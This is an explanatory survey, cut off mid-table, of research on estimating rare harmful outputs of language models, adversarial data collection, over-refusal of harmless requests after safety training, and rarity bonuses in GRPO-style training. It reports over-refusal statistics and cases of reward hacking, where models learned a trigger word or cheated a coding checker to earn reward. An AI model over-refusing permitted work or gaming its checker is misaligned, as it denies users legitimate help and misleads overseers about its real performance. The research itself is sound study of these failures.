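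An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and a false-alarm rate that would be negligible in an ordinary test can dominate a count of very rare events. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model were perfectly safe. The figure for Olmo suggests this judge was better than that. If it erred equally often on every request, its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was at most about 1 in 50,000.

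Checking 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often. They corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer, so one that is 50 times as likely under the altered model as under the original gets a weight of 0.02. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

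In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to events as rare as one in a billion. They train the altered model to make the event more common while keeping the weights from becoming too uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had also estimated independently. The independent estimates are valuable because a method that misses some of the ways an event can occur can give too low an estimate with no other sign of error.

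Rare failures can also be sampled without altering the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers with the original model and periodically shift effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to lead to the event. If such a method continues one unfinished answer in ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of the original's weight, so the total weight stays the same.

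Rare failures can also come from rare inputs, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance that a randomly drawn input makes a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice. It studies probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

### Training on the failures

To use failures for training, developers collect cases that the current model gets wrong, check the correct answers, add the cases to the training data and retrain. They can repeat the process with the retrained model. If they start with 10,000 ordinary examples and add 1,000 failures per round, failures make up half of the data after ten rounds, even if such cases are under 1% of the inputs the model receives in use. Which cases get this extra weight depends on the learner's behaviour, because each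 round adds cases that the current model gets wrong.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested a single round of adversarial collection in a randomised study. They asked 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some wrote ordinary questions, while others could see a model's answers and earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, answered exactly right. The adversarial questions used to train it were written to fool BERT.

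| Test | Trained on questions that fooled the model | Trained on a random sample of adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (adversarial, much of it numerical) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
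| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. Training only on the questions that had fooled the model usually gave worse results than training on a random sample of all the adversarial questions. Adding the questions to 23,100 existing ordinary examples narrowed the gap on several datasets but didn't reliably close it.

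The bonus changed what people asked about. In one set of ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in a set of the same size containing only questions BERT had answered incorrectly. BERT was probably already good at finding dates, so asking about them earned people less. A model trained on the resulting questions had fewer examples of a common type that it would still need to answer.

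In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds and got a more encouraging result. The model's task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Three groups of people wrote sentences for the same ten paragraphs, with each group writing 550 per round. The first group had no model to fool, the second tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 sentences that language researchers wrote without trying to fool any model.

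Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on data from the regularly updated version was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. Its training sentences were more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. A model given only the sentence, without the paragraph, answered correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still found them better value.

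Several differences may explain why the two studies disagree. When a model improves after every round, people can't keep earning bonuses with the same trick, so they cover more of the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because examples written to fool an unchanging model also worked better than ordinary data after 20 rounds, though by a smaller margin. Wallace and colleagues collected roughly 700 checked examples per paragraph, which may have been enough to cover both common and unusual cases. They also started with a model already trained on three large collections of ordinary examples.

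The choice of test probably matters most. Wallace and colleagues' main test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' results got worse mainly on other kinds of text. On two outside datasets, all three of Wallace and colleagues' kinds of training data gave similar accuracy, no better than the starting model's. Many rounds of adversarial collection can therefore improve a model on the material the collected data covers, but neither study shows a general benefit on unfamiliar material.

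### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training for language models often concentrates on harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary use. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected responses to harmless requests. They took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The harmless requests were either about 22,000 general ones or 248 that closely matched the harmful ones.

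| Measure | Before safety training | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database programming requests refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (one benchmark) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

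The researchers attribute this to the harmless wording in harmful requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video includes phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to refuse when it sees those phrases too. To make the matched examples, they had another language model remove the harmful part of each request and keep the rest. Like the pictures of waterbirds over land, these examples show the model which feature matters.

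Changing the weights helped much less. With no weight on harmless examples, the trained model refused all the harmless rewrites. When each harmless example counted four times as much as a harmful one, it still refused 71% of them, compared with under 4% before safety training.

Training directly on written refusals led to the extreme result of the model refusing maths problems. With reinforcement learning and the same general examples, the model refused no maths problems but still refused 98% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for certain phrases, which is a crude measure.

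The matched examples improved the tradeoff but did not remove it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the others resemble the general requests in the table. Out of 100,000 requests, the model trained with matched examples would refuse about 36,000 fewer harmless ones and answer about seven more harmful ones. A designer who preferred the general examples would be judging one harmful answer worse than about 5,000 needless refusals.

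Results from other models suggest that much of this over-refusal is avoidable. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. The figures for Airavata were 40.7% and 11.7%. Starting safety training earlier in pretraining may also help, since *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models trained this way refused fewer harmless requests.

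Developers sometimes choose to accept many needless refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a separate classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because the company thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new version of the classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it on new examples based on those rules. Questions about lab results and symptoms should now usually reach Fable 5, but professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

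## Rewarding rare correct answers in language-model training

Ordinary training can make a language model's rare correct answers even rarer. Some researchers therefore give extra weight to correct answers that the model seldom produces. An answer loses this bonus once the model gives it often.

### Learning from checkable answers

In this kind of training, a model attempts maths problems, programming tasks or formal proofs, and a program called a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It repeats four steps:

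1. The model generates a group of rollouts (complete answers) for one problem.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm gives each rollout an advantage, which is (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).
4. An update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If two of four rollouts are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also weights problems differently depending on their solve rates.

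GRPO limits the updates with clipping, which stops a correct answer from contributing once its probability has risen by a set fraction, and with a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

### How pass@1 can rise while variety falls

A model's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is also the formula for the chance of seeing a failure in repeated tests.

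Suppose a model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 22.5% and its pass@64 is 98%. If training raises A to 90% but cuts B to 0.5%, perhaps because B needs a different method, pass@1 doubles to 45% while pass@64 falls to 64%. Someone who reads only one answer will prefer the trained model, but someone who can generate 64 answers and keep any that pass a reliable checker will prefer the original.

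GRPO tends to favour methods that are already common. Suppose a model uses one correct method in 30% of its answers and another in 1%. Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, so the common method gets 30 times as much reinforcement on average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a correct answer that doesn't appear in a group gets no reinforcement and loses probability as the others gain it. *ReCo* (2026) measured the result in a small maths model, whose rollouts became increasingly similar in wording as its reward rose.

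GRPO can still produce new abilities despite this narrowing. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used GRPO to train a model to simplify logic circuits. The trained model could solve problems in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely solved in 1,024. In a separate task with artificial symbols, they traced similar gains to the model learning to combine several basic steps into one.

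### A discount for likely proofs

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied theorem proving in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. The researchers trained a DeepSeek model on 9,600 problems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other problems, standard GRPO clearly improved results for up to 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the model did worse than it had before this training.

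Raising pass@k at large k depends on rare successes. Suppose training multiplies every solve rate by 1.2. A problem with a solve rate of 50% gains 10 percentage points at pass@1 but almost nothing at pass@512, where success was already almost certain. A problem with a solve rate of 1 in 512 gains almost nothing at pass@1 but about 7 points at pass@512.

To see which proofs GRPO reinforced, He and colleagues ranked the rollouts for each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the untrained model. Training had usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already most likely, but almost never that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias. The rare proofs had all appeared in training, so a failure to sample them can't explain this. The GRPO objective doesn't itself favour likely proofs, and He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the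 bias.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, discounts a correct proof according to its rank:

reward = R × [1 − β(G − rank)/G].

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, G is the number of rollouts, and rank runs from 1 for the most likely rollout under the current model to G for the least likely. The strength of the discount, β, was 0.25.

Suppose that in a group of four, the likeliest and the least likely rollouts are correct.

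| Rollout | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (likeliest) | Yes | 0.81 | +0.78 | +1 |
| Rank 2 | No | 0 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Rank 3 | No | 0 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Rank 4 (least likely) | Yes | 1 | +1.19 | +1 |

The rare proof's reward is 23% higher than the common one's, but its advantage is 52% higher because GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both rewards.

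On easy problems, subtracting the mean reward can turn a discount into a penalty. If 31 of 32 rollouts are correct and the wrong one ranks last, the mean reward is 0.85. The 12 correct proofs with the highest probability have rewards below that, so training discourages them. He et al. write that correctness still determines the direction of each update because they skip groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. This example shows that skipping those groups doesn't guarantee that correct proofs are encouraged.

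The table below gives the number of training problems that the model solved in at least one of its 32 attempts. The model saw each problem only once, so it hadn't trained on any problem before attempting it.

| Training | Update passes per batch | KL penalty | Problems solved (of 9,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Discount | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
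| No discount | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| No discount | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Discount | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best run solved 205 more problems than standard GRPO. A second update pass and a stronger KL penalty gained 148 of these without the discount, and adding the discount gained the other 57. The second pass helps because common proofs reach the clipping limit first, leaving later updates to act on rarer ones. But it also makes each batch about a third slower, while the discount adds almost no time. The run with the discount and a single pass solved slightly more problems than either run with extra passes and no discount.

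On the 200 held-out problems, the discount substantially improved pass@k at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. When He and colleagues then trained on a larger set of 11,000 theorems, pass@128 on the held-out problems reached 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for the untrained model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version. DeepSeek's version did slightly better on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, with 51.2% against 50.6%.

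*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) criticizes ranking answers by their probability under the current model, because the ranking shifts as the model trains. It instead gives a bonus to correct answers that are improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This keeps the standard fixed, but an answer can keep receiving the bonus after it has become the model's usual one.

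### Grouping answers by strategy

Probability is also a crude measure of how unusual a method is. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so a long-winded version of a familiar proof can count as rare. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two answers may both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how much working they show, whereas factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different approach.

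Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, uses a larger language model as a judge. It reads all eight rollouts for a problem and groups them by overall strategy. If f rollouts share a strategy, the advantage of each becomes

GRPO advantage/f^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, three correct rollouts that share a strategy get as much reinforcement in total as one correct rollout with a strategy of its own. With α = 0, the method is ordinary GRPO.

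Hu and colleagues trained models separately on maths, physics and medical diagnosis. They report pass@k averaged over all values of k up to a limit, which is 64 in these results for Qwen2.5-7B. AIME is an American competition for strong school students. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields, and they used only the maths questions.

| Training | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam, maths | Physics | Medicine |
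|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 11.2% | 21.2% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 11.2% | 22.8% | 56.0% |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 16.0% | 13.8% | 23.6% | 56.4% |

Uniqueness-Aware RL's gains over GRPO were largest in maths and very small in medicine. With a limit of 256, it still beat GRPO in every subject, but on Humanity's Last Exam it only equalled the untrained model, at 29.1%. Results were similar for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 64. GRPO lowered the model's average on Humanity's Last Exam from 20.0% to 19.0%, while Uniqueness-Aware RL raised it to 21.7%.

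They also compared the model's solutions to 20 AIME problems with strategies people had published. In 32 attempts, the trained model covered more of these strategies than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five known strategies, while the untrained one found two. But the comparison didn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

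### What the division does to wrong answers

Wrong rollouts have negative advantages, so dividing by group size also shrinks their penalties. If six of eight rollouts fail using the same strategy, α = 1 cuts the penalty on each to a sixth of its usual size, while a wrong answer with a strategy of its own keeps its full penalty. The formula therefore penalizes each unusual failed attempt more than each common mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of encouraging exploration.

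The judge also groups right and wrong answers together. If a strategy succeeds in one rollout and fails in five others, the reinforcement for the successful rollout shrinks to a sixth as well, even though that success may be just what the model needs to learn from.

Hu and colleagues don't discuss these effects. They say only that wrong answers "remain penalized", which is true but leaves out how small the penalty can become.

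Two other methods avoid the problem. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) reweights only the correct rollouts and keeps the total reinforcement the same. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reweights only the wrong ones, penalizing repeated wrong answers more and rare ones less. The table compares the advantages in a group of eight rollouts, four correct and four wrong. In each set of four, three rollouts are alike and one is different. The table uses Hu's and Cao's formulas at full strength (α = 1), without Cao's later adjustments, and Liu's formula with its published settings.

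| Method | Three similar correct | One different correct | Three similar wrong | One different wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hu and colleagues | +0.33 | +1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Cao and colleagues | +0.67 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Liu and colleagues | +1 | +1 | −1.08 | −0.76 |

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that common mistakes deserve a larger penalty. On seven maths benchmarks, their change raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 36.8% to 38.4% with GRPO, and from 47.8% to 54.1% with DAPO, a more elaborate variant. Liu and colleagues group wrong answers by the final answer rather than by strategy, so this isn't a direct test of Hu's formula.

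Cao and colleagues also reran Uniqueness-Aware RL with less compute. Their version leaves penalties on wrong answers unchanged and uses a judge that reads only the beginning and end of each answer. On 90 AIME problems, it reached a pass@256 of 44.4%, compared with 47.8% for GRPO. On 200 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, it reached 39.5%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO. The gaps are only three and four problems in a single training run, so they are weak evidence about which method is better. The judge made training about 62% slower.

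Their own method replaces the judge with a fixed list of 27 cues, such as square roots, modular arithmetic or the words "Case 1", and slows training by only about 6%. It beat GRPO at pass@256 on AIME by 2.3 to 4.4 points in all three pairs of training runs, but was slightly worse at pass@1 in two of them.

Finding the right groups may not matter much. When Cao and colleagues assigned correct answers to groups at random, pass@128 rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, compared with 43.3% for groups based on cues. Random grouping therefore produced two fifths of the gain from cue-based grouping. Chance may account for some of these differences, because another GRPO run with the same training settings scored 41.7%.

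### Multiplying or adding the bonus

Multiplying the reward for correctness by a rarity factor, as He and colleagues do, means that a wrong answer earns zero however unusual it is. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the advantage, which shrinks penalties but never turns them into rewards. Adding a bonus for rarity would reward unusual wrong answers too.

GRPO makes this problem worse. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong and the strangest one gets a bonus of b. The mean reward is b/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.43b, so the strangest wrong answer has an advantage of +1.73. Because b cancels out, even a tiny bonus pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer. Without the bonus, the model would have learned nothing from this group.

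An added bonus for novelty can't make a wrong answer outrank a correct one if only correct answers can earn it. *ExTra* (2026) restricts its bonus this way and adds it after computing the GRPO advantages. Multiplying the reward by a bonus isn't always safe either. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some methods multiply the reward of a whole set of answers by the set's diversity. A varied set of wrong answers can then score higher than a repetitive set of correct ones.

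Experiments comparing adding two rewards with multiplying them have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that multiplying quality by diversity did better than adding them on one benchmark and about equally well on two others. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a checker's reward with a second reward for resembling human work. Adding or multiplying the two made little difference in fixing bugs. But in a coding task where the model could easily cheat the checker, adding them still rewarded cheating, while multiplying them drove the combined reward to zero once the second reward detected the cheating.

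A bonus for variety can lower accuracy even when it doesn't directly reward errors. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested an entropy bonus, which encourages a model to spread its probability over more answers. The bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but training with it did worse than standard GRPO on a set of 500 maths problems. The paper suggests that variety is more useful when a problem has many correct solutions.

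Older work on reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for rarity. A typical count-based exploration bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has visited a situation, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. In a maze, this rewards the learner for exploring dead ends, but the number of dead ends is limited and the bonus shrinks with each visit. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of different wrong answers, so if each counts as new, the bonuses may never run out. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) describes a language-model version by Song and colleagues that avoids some of this problem by counting how often each final answer has appeared, whatever the wording.

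The size of an added bonus is also hard to choose. *SUN* (2026) notes that the right size depends on the range of the learner's value estimates, which changes during training. It therefore divides the estimated value by the count instead of adding a bonus.

Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns an extra

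γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards along any path add up to −Φ(start). They can guide the learner along the way, but they can't make one route worth more than another in total. A bonus for rare correct answers is meant to do exactly that. If a designer used shaping of this kind with GRPO and scored only complete answers, every rollout for a problem would get the same extra amount, and subtracting the group mean would remove it.

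### When the checker is wrong

All these methods rely on the checker to grade rare answers correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of cases where checkers fail to do so. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A correct answer in an unusual form may therefore earn no reward, however large the bonus for rare correct answers.

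Wrongly accepted answers are more dangerous, because GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which researchers made the checker accept wrong answers if they contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model learned to use it and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's chance of reward and how often the model initially produced it.

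Rarity normally gives some protection against such errors, because the model seldom produces the answers that trigger them. A rare-case bonus weakens that protection. Suppose the checker accepts 40 of 64 rollouts, of which 36 use the usual method, two use a rare correct method and two are wrong but exploit the same flaw in the checker. The two wrong answers get 5% of the reinforcement under GRPO, a third if each group's reinforcement is divided by its size, and 16% with α = 0.5. None of these studies measured this effect in training, so its size is unknown.

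Some checking errors don't grow during training. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of programming problems with incomplete tests. Wrong programs raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the share of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow over 800 steps. A model can exploit an error much more easily if the same trick works on many problems.

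Lean's checker is far more reliable than most, but it verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. He and colleagues used statements that a program had translated from ordinary language. If a translation makes the assumptions contradictory, a short proof can exploit the contradiction without solving the intended problem. Such a proof would count as correct, and if it was also unusual, it would earn the full bonus.

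A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that guesses more widely can therefore raise its pass@256 without reasoning any better. In one of Cao and colleagues' comparisons, their method solved eight AIME problems that GRPO never solved, but only 12 of its 2,048 attempts at those problems were correct. GRPO solved four that their method missed, with six correct attempts out of 1,024. With so few correct attempts, some of these successes may have been lucky guesses.

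## Weighting hard problems, and the cost to single-attempt accuracy

A designer can also give the bonus to whole problems that a model seldom solves, whichever correct answer it finds. The weight then depends on the problem's solve rate p, the probability that one attempt is correct, so it changes as the model learns. Developers often do this to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, instead of pass@1, because the model will get several attempts at each problem when deployed. This may make the model worse at solving problems on the first attempt.

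### The pass@k weight

Changing the model's parameters affects a problem's pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, only by changing p, so the chain rule gives

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p.

Training for pass@1 follows the gradient of p, the probability that a single attempt solves the problem. Training for pass@k multiplies this gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is the problem's weight. There are k attempts, and each makes a difference to pass@k only if the other k − 1 all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1).

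With k = 8, a problem with a solve rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 8 × 0.9^7, or about 3.8. The weight falls to about 0.06 at a solve rate of 0.5 and to less than one millionth at 0.9. Any problem the model solves more than about 26% of the time counts for less than it would under pass@1.

### How common methods weight difficulty

Ordinary training methods also weight problems by difficulty. GRPO does this when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is close to √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out this division, so it follows the gradient of average pass@1. MaxRL (maximum likelihood reinforcement learning) maximises log p, whose slope is 1/p. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies GRPO's advantages by (1 − p)^γ, a factor borrowed from focal loss, and estimates p from the fraction of correct rollouts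 in the group.

*Don't Let Gains FADE*, a 2026 Meta study by Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, puts these and many other methods into a common form. The table gives the weight each method puts on the gradient of p, assuming large groups. Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row.

| Method | Weight | At p = 5% | At p = 50% | At p = 95% | Solve rate with the largest total push |
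|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 50% |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 1/√p | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 33% |
| MaxRL | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.1 | close to 0 |
| Pass@8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 | 11% |

The last column accounts for the size of the gradient of p. Other things being equal, this is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. A problem's total push on the model is therefore its weight times p(1 − p).

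Small groups limit these weights. The MaxRL weight 1/p equals the series 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, whose kth term is the pass@k weight divided by k. With groups of G rollouts, MaxRL includes only the first G − 1 terms, so the weight never exceeds 7 in groups of eight. A problem with a 1% solve rate then gets a weight of 6.8 instead of 100.

Researchers describe GRPO's "difficulty bias" in opposite terms because they use different measures of emphasis. GRPO gives very hard and very easy problems more weight than Dr. GRPO does, so some researchers complain that it overweights them. Others complain that it neglects hard problems, because its total push peaks at a solve rate of 50%.

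Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the effect of GRPO's division on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, each with a solve rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total push under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. The share from problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% under Dr. GRPO to 17.5% under GRPO.

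The shift is much smaller with groups of eight, because a group produces no update when its answers are all wrong or all right. At a solve rate of 5%, all eight answers are wrong 66% of the time. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the extreme problems supplied 14.3% of the push under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO. Even so, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average solve rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But the simulation gave each of its 6,000 problems a separate parameter, so, unlike in a language model, learning one problem could not affect another.

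### How problems interfere

On any single problem, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point in the same direction, because the weight is never negative. Yet training for pass@k can lower pass@1. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain that this can happen because all the problems share one set of parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another.

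They measure this with inner products. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching components. If it is negative, a small step along one gradient reduces whatever the other gradient would increase. Each problem x has an agreement score,

a(x) = inner product of the gradient of p(x) and the average gradient of p over all problems.

A positive score means that improving on this problem also tends to raise average pass@1, and a negative score means that it tends to lower it. If w(x) is the pass@k weight, training for pass@k conflicts with pass@1 exactly when

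average of w(x) × a(x) < 0.

Without the weights, the average score equals the squared length of the average gradient, so it can't be negative. The conflict can therefore occur only if some problems have negative scores and the weights are large enough to make those problems outweigh the others.

Suppose a model has two parameters and trains on three problems. The gradient of p is (1, 0) for each of two easy problems and (−0.8, 0.6) for a hard one. The average gradient is (0.4, 0.2), so the agreement scores are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. If all the weight goes to the hard problem, the update is (−0.8, 0.6), and its inner product with the average gradient is

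(−0.8 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.2) = −0.2.

If the solve rates are 90% for the easy problems and 10% for the hard one, a step of 0.01 times this update raises the hard problem to 11% and lowers each easy one to 89.2%. Average pass@1 falls by 0.2 percentage points. Average pass@8 rises by about 1.2 points, because the hard problem's pass@8 goes from 57.0% to 60.6% and the easy problems stay near 100%.

The conflict begins once the hard problem has more than four times the weight of each easy one. If the solve rates are 10% on the hard problem and 90% on the easy ones, pass@2 gives the hard problem nine times the weight. If they are 20% and 60%, the ratio of the weights under pass@k is 2^(k−1), which first exceeds four at k = 4. If the hard problem's gradient were (0.8, 0.6) instead, all the scores would be positive and no weight could cause a conflict.

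Barakat and colleagues prove that the conflict always occurs above some value of k if the problems with clearly negative scores all have lower solve rates than the rest. They acknowledge that this condition may not always hold. A designer considering a large k therefore needs to know which problems are hard for the model and whether learning them helps or harms the others.

### Interference in language models

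Barakat and colleagues looked for the conflict in two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using school competition problems from the MATH dataset. For the Llama-based model, they kept 86 problems with solve rates below 10% and 464 with rates above 85%. Agreement scores were mostly negative for the hard problems and positive for the easy ones. Applying the pass@k weights changed the average score from +0.0028 to −0.0011. For the Qwen-based model, with only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones, the average went from +0.030 to −0.274.

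This test shows that a few hard problems can outweigh many easy ones. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in training, because it left out all medium-difficulty problems and measured gradients only at the model's last hidden layer.

They also trained a small maths model for pass@8, in five runs of 500 steps with 2,000 problems each. The table gives the average results on 500 other MATH problems. The cosine is the inner product after rescaling both gradients to length 1.

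| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The model's pass@1 fell by 2.4 points, while its pass@8 rose by about 1.7 points. The gradients started to conflict early, as the theory predicts. But these changes are measured against the untrained model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from other effects of training on a small set of problems.

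Other evidence suggests that training on one problem often improves performance on others. Decugis and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and make other changes to software. Its pass@1 rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks and from 44% to 77% on a benchmark of unseen tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from skills that the tasks shared. Designers should therefore measure the agreement score for their particular model and dataset rather than assume it is negative for every hard problem.

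### Milder weights

Pass@8 weighting gives a problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts more than 800,000 times as much weight as one that it solves in seven of eight. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 gives the harder problem only 2.6 times as much weight, so the easier one still influences training.

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with groups of eight, except where the table lists a different setup. The other tasks tested instruction following, logic and science.

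| Training | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other tasks pass@1 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
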